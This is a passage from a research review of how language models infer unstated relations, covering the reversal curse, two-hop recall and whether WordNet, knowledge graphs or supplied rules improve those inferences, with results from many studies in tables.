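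*Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) tested for the same order in vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. Only two of ten models, Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B, passed initial checks that they could recognise the objects and understand "all" and "some". Both followed the human order, whether the question referred to a picture of a bear or to "my bear". In the middle layers of the 8B model, "every bear" produced activity similar to "all bears", and "certain bears" to "some bears", so the model was not responding only to the specific words. The researchers did not test whether this activity caused the answers.

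These two models therefore distinguish a strict rule from a default when the wording marks the difference. Ordinary text often leaves the difference unmarked, as in the earlier examples "mammals have lungs" and "birds fly".

*DERELAB* (2026) generates hierarchies of invented words to test how models handle exceptions. In these hierarchies, a broad category has some property, a narrower category can lack it, and a still narrower one can regain it. Because the words are invented, the model cannot rely on recall or on similarity between real animals. It has to follow the links and let the most specific statement override the others.

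So far, the evidence for rule-like inheritance comes mostly from small models. The experiments with invented properties and with pictures used models of at most 9 billion parameters, and the GPT-4 that Han and colleagues tested is from 2023. Rodriguez, Padmanabhan, Xu and their colleagues measured the probability of "yes" or "no" immediately after the question. A current model that is allowed to reason before answering can first write that a penguin is a bird and then apply the rule to that sentence. Similarity might affect its immediate answer much more than its final one.

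## Can models derive inverse and multi-step relations from facts they have learned?

To answer a question about a Lundehund's lungs, a model must recall both premises from its weights and combine them, which most of the inheritance tests do not require. Researchers have studied this harder case mainly through inverse inferences, such as concluding that Carl is Ann's child because Ann is Carl's parent, and two-hop questions, which combine two facts linked by a bridge entity.

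Inverse and multi-step relations are easy to derive from a knowledge graph, because a program can follow a stored link in either direction and then follow another link from there. Language models do much worse when they have to answer immediately from facts in their weights.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed the film "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts, and always after it in another 30. They trained the model on 30 wordings of each fact, then tested it with questions in both orders.

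| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are more surprising. When the question gave a description that had always followed the name in training, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one from the same data. Other model sizes, a larger dataset and extra facts that appeared in both orders made no difference.

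Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. They then gave it the parent's name from each of the 1,573 child-parent pairs it had produced and asked for the child. GPT-4 succeeded for only 33%, even though it needed just one right answer in ten attempts. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

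GPT-4 easily reversed the original statement when it was in the prompt, so the difficulty is in recalling a fact in the reverse direction when it is stored in the model's weights.

In a taxonomy, models can have more trouble going from a category to its members than from a member to its category. From "The Lundehund is a breed of dog from Norway", a model learns to go from "Lundehund" to "dog", which is the direction required for inheritance. Answering "Which dog breeds come from Norway?" requires the opposite direction, so a model might leave the Lundehund off that list and still describe it correctly when a user names it.

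### Why forward training leaves the reverse entry empty

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that the curse occurs in a very small transformer, the type of network that most language models use. It has one layer, and its input is a person s and a relation r, which it weights equally. The score for a possible answer y is

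score(y | s, r) = ½ (W[y, s] + W[y, r]),

where W is a table of learned weights with a row for each answer and a column for each input.

Suppose the training data say that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan. Training raises W[Bob, Alice] and W[Dan, Carol]. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on two other entries, W[Alice, Bob] and W[Carol, Bob], and nothing in the training data makes either one larger. Alice and Carol get exactly the same score under the theorem, so the model can only guess.

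Many tables would fit the training data, including some with the right reverse entries. The proof relies on an earlier result that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm among those that get every training answer right by a fixed margin. The nuclear norm is the sum of a table's singular values. In a simplified example with only Alice and Bob and no columns for relations, the forward fact puts a 1 in one cell of a two-by-two table, which gives a norm of 1. Putting a 1 in the reverse cell as well would double the norm without improving any training answer.

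Ma and colleagues then add sentences that contain no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They call these an identity bridge. In the simplified table, the bridge fills two more cells.

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer: Alice** | 1 | ? |
| **Answer: Bob** | 1 | 1 |

With a 0 in the empty cell, the norm is 2.24. A 1 makes the two rows identical and lowers the norm to 2.00, so filling in the reverse entry is now the simpler solution. The full problem has more constraints, but Ma and colleagues prove that the reverse entry is still large enough to give the right answer.

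The proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". This assumption builds the inverse relation into the model, but the model still fails without the bridge.

The remedy was less reliable in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 randomly matched couples, and accuracy on reverse questions rose from about zero to about 50%, but only when they reworded the bridge as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but about 10% for three-token names. The model also tended to repeat the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

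### Is the relation or the word order to blame?

"A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A" differ in both the relation and the order of the names. A model that has learned the first statement might fail to infer the second because it has not learned that "father" and "son" are inverses, or because it cannot recall A when given B.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two explanations. They generated families with invented names, described them in simple sentences and trained GPT-2-style models on the text from scratch. For the training families, the text gave each relation in both directions. For 500 test families, it gave only one. After reading "A is the father of B", a model could then face either of these questions:

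| Question | Answer | Requires the inverse relation? | Order of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | B | Yes | Same as in training |
| Who is the father of B? | A | No | Reversed |

With 2,000 training families, the models answered the first kind of question correctly more than 95% of the time, though it should have been the harder kind if they had not learned the inverse relation. They did far worse when the order was reversed.

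The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as "friend", where there is no second relation to learn. It was almost absent for people's jobs, which the text described in both orders, and in a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. These results are good evidence that word order is the main cause, at least in small models trained on simple sentences. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the order test on a model already trained on ordinary text.

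In the same study, the researchers measured how much text a model needs before it learns the logic of a relation. They put one direction of a relation in the prompt, using people who never appeared in training, and had the model complete the other direction. Accuracy was near zero with 2,000 training families and rose steeply with more.

Accuracy on inverse relations also rose with varied wording. With 10,000 families, it was 13.5% when the corpus had one version of each family's paragraph and 95.0% when it had ten differently worded versions. Each version added a paragraph to the corpus, so the amount of text grew along with the variety.

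GPT-2 small, already trained on ordinary text, improved sharply at a similar point. Its accuracy stayed below 40% with up to 30,000 families and reached about 99% with 50,000. Learning the rule that a father's father is a grandfather took more data. Models trained from scratch scored near zero on it with 50,000 families and 47.6% with 100,000.

These scores are all for facts in the prompt. When the facts were in the weights, adding families eventually made the models worse. Accuracy on the unstated relations of the test families fell from over 95% to below 5% with 200,000 training families. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the number of names that a model of fixed size had to memorise, and adding layers restored much of the accuracy. Evidently, a model can learn a rule well and still fail to apply it because it has not retained the necessary fact.

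### Do the remedies connect the two directions?

If word order is the problem, one remedy is to train on both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues used every training text twice, once as written and once with its words reversed but names kept intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). Changing what the model has to predict can also help. GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0% (*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, 2023).

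These methods raise scores, but a model could get the same scores by storing each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for a connection between the two directions. They tested two training methods that hide some of the words. In one, the model fills each gap using the text on both sides. In the other, a left-to-right model reads a passage with gaps and then learns to produce the complete passage. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored near zero on the same reversals.

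| Test | Text on both sides | Left to right, with gaps | Training never hides the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, training on "A is B" sometimes hid B but never A, so the model was never trained to recover A from the rest of the sentence. Accuracy on the reverse question fell to zero. Hiding words therefore seems to work by using the same sentence to train the reverse direction, rather than by teaching the model to derive one direction from the other.

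The models' internal activity supported the same conclusion. The pattern for a fact remained far from the pattern for its reverse. If reversal were a single reusable operation, the change from a fact to its reverse might have a recognisable form. But a probe could not distinguish that change from the change to an unrelated fact in the left-to-right model, or to another fact about the same entity in the other model. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models appear to store the two directions as separate entries, though their probe could detect only linear patterns.

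A proof about a one-layer diffusion model is consistent with this account. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) show that hiding A in "A is B" during training strengthens an entry that leads from B to A. The network stores that entry without regard to position, so it can also use it when a question puts B first. In the table about Alice and Bob, such training would fill both cells because it sometimes hides each name. The model would answer both questions without inferring either cell from the other.

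### Two-hop questions from memory

Inheritance is more like a two-hop question than a reversal, because both steps, from "Lundehund" to "dog" and from "dog" to "has lungs", run forwards.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled which facts a model had seen combined. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person a birthday, an employer, four other attributes, a friend and an enemy, and trained GPT-2 models from scratch on these biographies. For an "exposed" group of people, most versions of the training text also included two-hop facts, such as when a person's friend was born. For the held-out group, the text gave only single facts. Nobody in one group was a friend or enemy of anyone in the other.

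The researchers fine-tuned each model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people, then tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group. The table shows four of the nine versions.

| Two-hop facts in the training text | Exposed people, two hops | Held-out people, single facts | Held-out people, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 89% | 2% |
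| Sentences that do not name the friend | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as triples | 76% | 82% | 1% |

In the first row, the model could recall almost every fact about the held-out people but combine almost none of them. Forgetting does not explain the result in the last row either, because if the model recalled each fact 82% of the time and its errors were independent, it should have answered about 67% of the two-hop questions.

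Sentences that named the friend did not help on their own, probably because they supplied the middle step that the model would later have to find without help. No version scored above 2% on three-hop questions, even for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. A Llama-style network gave much the same results, scoring at most 78% for exposed people and 2% for the others.

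Large models do better with real facts. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) used Wikidata to write questions that require a chain of facts, such as what year the director of *Jaws* was born. They tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three large models with public weights, and switched off written reasoning. They tested a model on a chain only if it could answer a question about each fact in it, and they removed chains with obvious shortcuts.

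From memory, the models answered 37–64% of two-hop questions, which join two facts, but at most 12% of questions that join four. This drop is steeper than accumulating errors would produce. If the best model had made each additional join as reliably as the first, it would have answered about 26% of the four-fact questions (0.64³).

All three models answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains. All three scored at least 94% on questions that required three facts. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81% with four facts, 58% with five and 29% with six.

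Models sometimes struggle to combine facts in the prompt, even over two steps. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a list of links between 50 to 60 points in a random network. The three models could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Each step in the Wikidata questions names a relation with a single answer, whereas a point in the network has three neighbours on average, and the model also has to rule out points directly linked to the starting point.

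### Why some combinations work and others fail

Two-hop accuracy from memory was about 1% for the held-out people in Karmim and colleagues' study and 37–64% for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. These three models are far larger than GPT-2, but size alone made no difference in Karmim and colleagues' tests, which went up to 774 million parameters. Another difference is that Karmim and colleagues knew exactly which facts their models had seen combined. Nobody has published this information for the three larger models, whose training text probably combines many facts about well-known films and people.

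In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) help explain which kind of exposure matters. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 random facts written in symbols. They also used 95% of the facts in two-hop training examples, but showed the other 5% only on their own. They then tested the model on new combinations of the facts.

| First fact | Second fact | Result |
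|---|---|---|
| Also used in two-hop examples | Also used in two-hop examples | Perfect after long training |
| Seen only on its own | Also used in two-hop examples | Improves later in training |
| Also used in two-hop examples | Seen only on its own | Fails |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Fails |

Success depended on the second fact. The researchers traced the computation through the network's eight layers to explain why. The model identified the bridge entity by the fifth layer, so the upper layers had to look up the second fact. But when the model had learned that fact in isolation, the lower layers did the lookup and the upper layers only passed on the answer, so the fact was stored too early in the network for the second step to use.

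If that explanation is right, running the signal through the same layers twice should help, because the second pass can use facts stored in the lower layers. Zhang and colleagues built such a looped model. Its accuracy was 97% when only the second fact had been seen on its own, and 84% when both facts had. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the corresponding scores were 79% and 66%.

Karmim and colleagues' held-out people belong in the last row of the table, since the training text never combined any of their facts. DeepSeek and Kimi have probably seen some of the facts in *ImplicitHop* combined and others only alone, which would produce scores in between. This explanation reconciles the two studies, but nobody has checked it against the large models' training text. More layers may also help, because a deeper network could store a fact in more than one place. Karmim and colleagues leave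 open whether related facts that merely appear in the same long document can substitute for explicit two-hop sentences.

On this account, the question about the Lundehund's lungs is one of the easier ones. The rare fact, that the Lundehund is a dog, comes first, and a model could have combined the second fact, that dogs have lungs, with facts about many other breeds. A question that reaches the Lundehund only at the second step, such as which country a certain kennel's breed comes from, should be harder. The comparison is imperfect because the rarely used facts in Zhang and colleagues' work were about entities that also appeared in many other facts, whereas the imagined corpus mentions the Lundehund only once.

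### What changes when the facts are in the prompt?

A transformer can attend to any earlier token in its prompt. If the prompt contains "Plato taught Aristotle" followed by the question "Who taught Aristotle?", the model can find "Aristotle" in the first sentence and return the other name, without needing a stored association from Aristotle to Plato.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that training stores information in a form suited to the current task, which can make it unavailable for a different task later. They trained a small model on many codebooks, each listing a substitute for each symbol. The model could recite a codebook and could encode a message when the codebook was in the prompt. When the codebook was not in the prompt, the model failed on any substitution that it had seen in the codebook but never in a training message.

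Putting the relevant training document back in the prompt largely solved this problem and also solved a reversal test on which the model had scored close to zero. The researchers picked out the right document themselves and mixed it with irrelevant ones, so the result shows what a very good search system could achieve. The model also had to learn how to use such documents. When no document in its training text contained both directions of a relation, it scored only about 12% on reversals, even with the right document in the prompt.

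In their earlier fine-tuning study, Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. The model scored near zero on reversals after fine-tuning, but almost perfectly with the whole dataset in its prompt. Fine-tuning alone did produce some correct reversals in the nonsense-word hierarchy, perhaps because related facts gave the model another way to connect the terms. A model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can connect eagles to birds through wings. *Latent learning* weakened such associations in its version of the hierarchy, and accuracy fell.

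Documents in the prompt helped least with the held-out categories, and two features of the test may partly explain this. For their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues included only one in eight documents in the prompt, which could have left out the one fact that a held-out category depended on. Nonsense words also seem to make long prompts harder to use, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense lowered accuracy considerably. The other tests on the hierarchy shared these features and still improved more, so they don't fully explain the difficulty. The perfect two-hop scores in *ImplicitHop* suggest that a current model would do better if its prompt held a short list of facts that included both premises.

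Developers can also fine-tune a model on inferences drawn from documents in a prompt. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the training documents and write out what followed from them, including reversals, then added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. This improved accuracy on most tests, often beyond what the model achieved with the documents in its prompt. But developers have to generate the conclusions before they know which ones users will need. A knowledge graph could also supply such conclusions.

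### What changes when the model writes out its steps?

A model that first writes that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* splits a two-hop question into two single-fact questions. Spielberg, the bridge entity, now appears in the model's own text, so the model starts looking up the second fact from its lowest layer, as it did when it learned that fact.

An experiment with a looped model suggests that how a model represents the bridge entity matters as much as whether it finds it. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the model on two separate sets of 500 entities but showed it two-hop examples from only one. It correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about that set and 8.3% of those about the other. For both sets, it gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 after the first pass through its layers, but the vector it carried into the second pass did not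 closely resemble the vector for the entity's name. When the researchers blended the two vectors in roughly equal parts, accuracy approached 100% on both sets with no further training. Having the model write the name down should have a similar effect, because it then receives the name as input like any other word.

Writing out the middle step could greatly improve a model's answers to two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues' model recalled 97% of single facts but answered only 1% of two-hop questions without writing out that step. If it could write out the step and its errors were independent, it would be expected to answer about 94%. Fu and colleagues describe the performance of large models with written reasoning as excellent. Detkov and colleagues kept reasoning off throughout, so their scores probably understate what a user gets from the same model with reasoning on.

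Written steps help only if the model writes the relevant ones. For example, the question about wood smoke and the dog doesn't mention lungs. If the model doesn't mention them either, it has to make the connection without writing it out.

Reversals are also harder to break into steps. If a model is asked to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, no intermediate fact leads it to Tom Cruise. It could list famous actors and recall each one's mother, which uses the direction it learned. That might work for a film star, but there would be no obvious list to start from for someone less famous. Inferring that a Lundehund has lungs requires no such search, because text usually states each step in the direction the model needs.

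## Does giving a model structured knowledge improve its inferences?

If inferring unseen relations requires structured knowledge, adding such knowledge should improve a model's answers about them. Researchers have tried this by changing the training objective, by changing the training data, and by supplying a knowledge graph or its rules with the question. A clear improvement would show that structured knowledge helps, but not that inference requires it.

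An improvement can also have two sources. A coverage gain comes from having more facts, and an inference gain comes from deriving more from the same facts. Suppose a model with access to a knowledge graph correctly answers that a Lundehund has lungs. If the graph contains the triple (Lundehund, has, lungs), the model only had to look it up, so the gain is in coverage. If the graph contains only the triple (Lundehund, is-a, dog), the improvement is a mixture, because the graph supplied one premise and the model had to supply the other, that dogs have lungs, and draw the conclusion.

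To test whether a knowledge graph improves a model's inferences or just supplies the answers, researchers can leave the answers out of the graph. They can also train a second model on the same text without the graph, or replace the graph's triples with random ones.

### Building WordNet into the training objective

Mircea and Cheung (2023), in *BALAUR*, added WordNet's relations to the training of a BERT model, which learns to fill in hidden words. BALAUR has a small extra network, or head, for each of four relations: hypernymy, hyponymy, synonymy and antonymy. When a sentence contains "fox", the hypernymy head turns the model's activity for that word into a vector. Training then moves this vector closer to the one for "canine" and further from those for unrelated concepts. For n related pairs of a word i and a concept j, the extra loss is

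L_r = −(1/n) Σ log [ exp(S_ij) / Σ_k exp(S_ik) ],

where S measures similarity and k runs over the concepts. Training adds the average of the four losses to the usual one, so the model does better if its activity for a word also carries information about the word's category.

The comparison model trained on the same text but lacked the heads. In the first two tests below, the models completed prompts such as "a daisy is a type of". In the other two, they judged whether one sentence entails another, after fine-tuning on a general collection of sentence pairs.

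| Test | Text alone | With BALAUR |
|---|---|---|
| Right broader word in the top five guesses | 14.7% | 15.4% |
| Right narrower word in the top five guesses | 10.7% | 14.6% |
| Entailments such as "in a taxi", so "in a car" | 65.5% | 76.9% |
| Entailments such as "not in a car", so "not in a taxi" | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Both models failed completely when "not" reversed the direction of the entailment. After fine-tuning on negated and non-negated examples, BALAUR scored 93.0% on negated sentences and the comparison model scored 80.3%. The test used different words from the fine-tuning examples. BALAUR did not learn how negation works from its heads, but they seem to have made negation easier to learn.

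Training on the tested words' own is-a links can't explain all of the gain, because accuracy also rose, from 58.3% to 72.2%, on sentences without negation whose key words had no such links in BALAUR's training. However, BALAUR also became better at predicting hidden words in general, which could explain this rise without any inference from the hierarchy. Mircea and Cheung suggest that a model that has learned that a Xoloitzcuintli is a dog could infer many of the breed's properties, but they did not test this. When they tried to adapt the method to already trained models, those models lost much of what they had learned.

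*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes another objective, a loss that favours answers consistent with a given set of rules as well as facts. With little training data, it made models more consistent than ordinary fine-tuning did, and they extended what they had learned to similar unseen facts more systematically. The second result is closer to an improvement in inference, although the similarity of the unseen facts to the training facts might explain part of it.

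### Would random triples help as much?

Extra input can improve a model even if the content is useless, for example by making the model less likely to memorise its training examples. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced the relevant triples in several earlier systems with random ones. One of these systems, K-BERT, adds triples to a sentence while a model learns a task such as finding medical terms. The researchers also tested a simpler method that adds only short category information from WordNet, such as that Grumpy Cat is a cat and an animal. In that test, the model had to name the relation expressed in a sentence.

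| What the model received | Medical terms, K-BERT (F1) | Relations, WordNet categories (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 92.5 | 84.9 |
| Text and random triples | 93.9 | 83.4 |
| Text and relevant triples | 94.0 | 87.3 |

Random triples produced nearly all of K-BERT's gain over text alone. Without that comparison, the entire gain would have looked like a benefit of medical knowledge. Replacing the triples with random numbers gave a score of 93.8. The other systems showed equally small differences between relevant and random triples.

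The WordNet categories helped, since random ones lowered the score. They made little difference on another task, identifying the types of things in a sentence. In a small test with ChatGPT, adding categories raised accuracy from 88% to 92%, while adding all the available facts about each entity left it at 88%. Fu and colleagues conclude that a few clean triples are more useful than many complicated ones. These tasks mostly test how well a model reads a sentence, so they provide little evidence about whether it can infer relations that no text states. The comparison with random categories does show why BALAUR's results would be more convincing with a similar comparison using shuffled WordNet links.

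### Fine-tuning on WordNet

In *TaxoLLaMA*, Moskvoretskii, Neminova and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 44,772 is-a links. A typical training item gives the word "tiger" and its definition, and the model has to answer "big cat". They also trained a version on data that excluded every term in their tests. The table gives each version's mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100. A question scores 100 if the first answer is right, 50 if the second is the first right one, and so on.

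| Test | All of WordNet | WordNet without the test terms | All of WordNet, then examples from the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 38.1 | 37.7 | 54.4 |
| Medicine | 43.1 | 42.2 | 77.3 |
| Music | 42.7 | 44.4 | 80.6 |
| Italian | 2.0 | 1.5 | 51.6 |
| Spanish | 2.2 | 2.1 | 57.4 |

Removing the test terms hardly changed the scores, so they do not depend on the model having seen those terms in WordNet. But Llama 2 had probably already been trained on ordinary text containing many of them, and the researchers did not report how it did on these tests before fine-tuning. Definitions can also contain the answer. The one for "tiger" begins "large feline", so the model only has to rephrase it.

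The large gains in the last column probably reflect the format and conventions of each benchmark. In every domain except music, 50 examples were enough to beat the best earlier system.

TaxoLLaMA did much worse on taxonomies that share little with WordNet. *Large Language Models for Creation, Enrichment and Evaluation of Taxonomic Graphs* (Moskvoretskii, Nikishina and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's two versions scored between 6.6 and 8.5 on research topics in computer science and psychology, where the best earlier system scored about 58. Further training on those taxonomies raised TaxoLLaMA's scores to about 30 at most. Only 5% of the topics appear in WordNet. Flaws in the benchmark also partly explain the low scores. For example, it places "olfactory toxicity in fish" under neuroscience.

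About three quarters of the errors in these tests and the hypernym tests above were overly broad answers. These errors are fairly harmless for inheritance, because a model that classifies the Lundehund as a mammal rather than a dog can still infer that it has lungs, though not that it barks. Training on a mix of word classes was more harmful. On a test of whether one verb entails another, TaxoLLaMA had an average precision of 51.6%, compared with 69.5% for a version trained only on verbs.

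These tests all cover is-a links or entailment between words, not the properties that a category's members inherit. *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (2024) tests one kind of inference, transitivity, more cleanly. It trains models on WordNet's 75,850 direct links and tests them on the 587,658 indirect links that follow from them.

### Training from scratch on a family graph

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, invented 1,000 families and wrote each fact as a bare triple, such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall". The training data contained all eight relations for half of the families, but left out every father and mother relation for the other half. A model could infer the missing facts from the others. For example, if B is A's husband and C is B's son, then B is C's father.

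The researchers trained 27 models with 206 million parameters each on this data. The models differed only in their random starting point and in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training and so discourages memorisation. All 27 learned the training facts perfectly. The models with weight decay below 1.0 failed on the withheld facts. At higher settings, some models got nearly all of them right, while others still failed. So the graph data alone was not enough to produce the inference.

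To find out what distinguished the successful models, Kim and colleagues looked for a bilinear pattern in the vectors for people's names. In this pattern, each relation r has a matrix M_r, and the score for the claim that o is the r of s is

score(s, r, o) = sᵀ M_r o.

The score is bilinear, so doubling either vector doubles it. In a simplified case, each person's vector has a 1 in a position unique to that person and zeros elsewhere. The matrix for "husband" then has a 1 in Ann's row and Ben's column. Transposing the matrix, which swaps its rows and columns, moves the 1 to Ben's row and Ann's column and gives the matrix for "wife". Multiplying the matrix for "mother" by the one for "husband" gives the matrix for "father". The same few matrices therefore cover both inverse and two-step relations.

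In a successful model, matrices fitted to middle-layer activity for 125 families correctly identified more than 95% of relations in 125 other families. Guessing within the right family would score 33%. Transposing and multiplying the matrices also worked as expected. In a model that had failed on the withheld facts, all these scores were low.

When the researchers edited the models to change who a woman's husband was, both kinds learned the new fact, but only models with the bilinear pattern also updated the new husband's wife and the children's father. The strength of the pattern closely predicted how well edits spread to related facts (R² = 0.94). The researchers did not test whether removing the pattern made inference fail, so the pattern may accompany the ability to infer without causing it.

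This is good evidence of an inference gain, and it overcomes the reversal curse in a case where the names appear in the opposite order from training. But it comes from unusually favourable conditions:

- Everyone in a family shares a surname, which appears in the question and narrows the answer to three people. In the reversal tests with invented celebrities, the question contained no such clue.
- The training data has about 318 million tokens for 30,000 facts, or more than 10,000 tokens per fact. The Lundehund's corpus had one sentence.
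- No comparison model learned the same facts from ordinary prose, so the result does not show that the triples themselves made the difference. Karmim and colleagues also added triples to their training text, and it did not help with people whose facts the model had never seen combined.

The successful models have only learned structure, yet they can update related facts after a single edit. This ability is usually given as a reason to use explicit structure. It is still unknown whether large models trained on ordinary text contain anything similar.

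### Supplying a graph with the question

A system can also search a knowledge graph and put the relevant triples in the prompt. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested which triples matter by removing up to 30% of those supplied for each of 1,050 questions. It compared 13 systems, including language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Triples removed | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|
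| Chosen at random | Loss of 2 to 12 points |
| Near the subject of the question, but not touching the answer | From a loss of 4 points to a gain of 24 |
| Near the answer | Loss of 10 to 21 points |

The systems depended most on triples close to the answer, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the graph containing the facts needed. Removing background information often reduced performance only slightly, and sometimes improved it by removing distractions. Removing triples near the answer did less harm when the graph supplied more triples, so some systems may have used other triples to reach the answer.

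Some systems try to infer the missing triples. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) tests this by deleting facts needed for the answer, such as Cupertino's time zone, so that the language model has to recall them or work them out from what remains. But in Wang and colleagues' comparison, the Generate-on-Graph system lost 19.8 points when triples near the answer were missing, while two other systems using the same 7-billion-parameter model lost less than 12.

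*Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses knowledge of relations to select which facts from a graph to give a model. Given "who did vladimir lenin marry?", the program finds similar training questions, looks up which relations people had marked as leading to the answer, and follows those relations through the graph. On WebQSP, a set of human-written questions, this produced about 15 facts per question. Seven open models got 54.1% of the answers exactly right with these facts, compared with 43.9% when given 100 facts ranked by relevance.

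Both sets come from the same graph, so adding facts alone does not explain the result. But the program does much of the inferring by choosing the path. Without human labels for the training questions, the score fell to 47.4%. The program also generalised poorly to new combinations of relations. Of 63 questions that needed a combination absent from training, it found an answer it rated as reliable for only four, and all four were wrong. When a needed fact was missing, the open models answered correctly from what they had already learned at most 4.7% of the time.

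### Supplying the rules

Rules are a better test of inference because they add no facts about the particular people or things in a question. Jwa and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 264 questions from CLUTRR, a benchmark of questions about how two family members are related. When they gave it the kinship rules that had generated the answers, its accuracy rose from 44.7% to 89.0%.

The rules probably produced this large gain mainly by specifying which interpretation GPT-5 should use, rather than by improving its inferences. In nearly half of CLUTRR's questions, the facts don't settle the answer for real families, for example because someone could be a step-relative. The prompt also allowed GPT-5 to reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory. In another comparison, GPT-5 scored 91.7% on this set without the rules, apparently because it had to choose an answer.

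A program can also apply rules to a model's answers. *BeliefBank* (2021) stores the answers as symbols, applies rules such as "birds have wings", and reverses answers that conflict with the rest (for example, "a swallow is a fish"). This made the answers more consistent and more accurate. The combined system therefore makes better inferences, although the program does the inferring and the language model is unchanged.

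Such checks work only if the system has enough related facts to compare. Jwa and colleagues' rule-based check caught at least 99.8% of the contradictions they added to family stories. But the main check needs a second path between the two things that a fact links, and in the compact sets of facts for questions that people wrote, only 2.5% of the facts linking named things had one. When the researchers put a false fact in the graph itself, 43.1% of the affected WebQSP questions ended in a wrong answer that the checks missed. Explicit knowledge is easier for people to inspect, but a program may still miss errors in it.

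### Do stronger models still benefit?

The training experiments used small models, and the advantage of fine-tuning on WordNet seems less certain with newer models. The journal version of *TaxoLLaMA* compares models on four tasks, such as finding a broader term or a word that fits between two others. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Fine-tuned on WordNet? | Mean score |
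|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a few examples | No | 0.143 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with a few examples | No | 0.259 |
| TaxoLLaMA, based on Llama 2 7B | Yes | 0.247 |
| TaxoLLaMA, based on Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.265 |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the score of Llama 3.1, but Qwen2.5 did almost as well with only a few examples in its prompt. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also report a score of 0.317 for a version trained only to give broader terms, but its training data covered all of WordNet and so may have included the test terms.

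Stronger models also gained less from carefully selected triples. With reasoning on, GPT-5 did about equally well on WebQSP with the compact set and the 100 ranked facts. On a harder set of questions, Jwa and colleagues found that the seven open models did equally well with either, while stronger models scored 3.5 to 7.6 points higher with the ranked facts. The stronger models could evidently find what they needed among more facts, and the program's selection sometimes left out useful ones.

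## How do relation-specific benchmarks work, and what do they report?

A relation-specific benchmark scores a model separately on each named relation, so that people can compare, for example, how well it handles is-a links and part-whole links. It is reusable, unlike many of the tests described so far, which researchers built for a single experiment. Five benchmark designs are common.

| What the model does | Sample item | What earns a point |
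|---|---|---|
| Fills in a missing term | The capital of France is … | "Paris" is the most probable word |
| Ranks full statements | The capital of Uganda is Kampala / Thimphu / Buenos Aires | The true statement is the most probable |
| Names the relation | Definitions of "robin" and "bird" | The model answers that the second is a broader kind |
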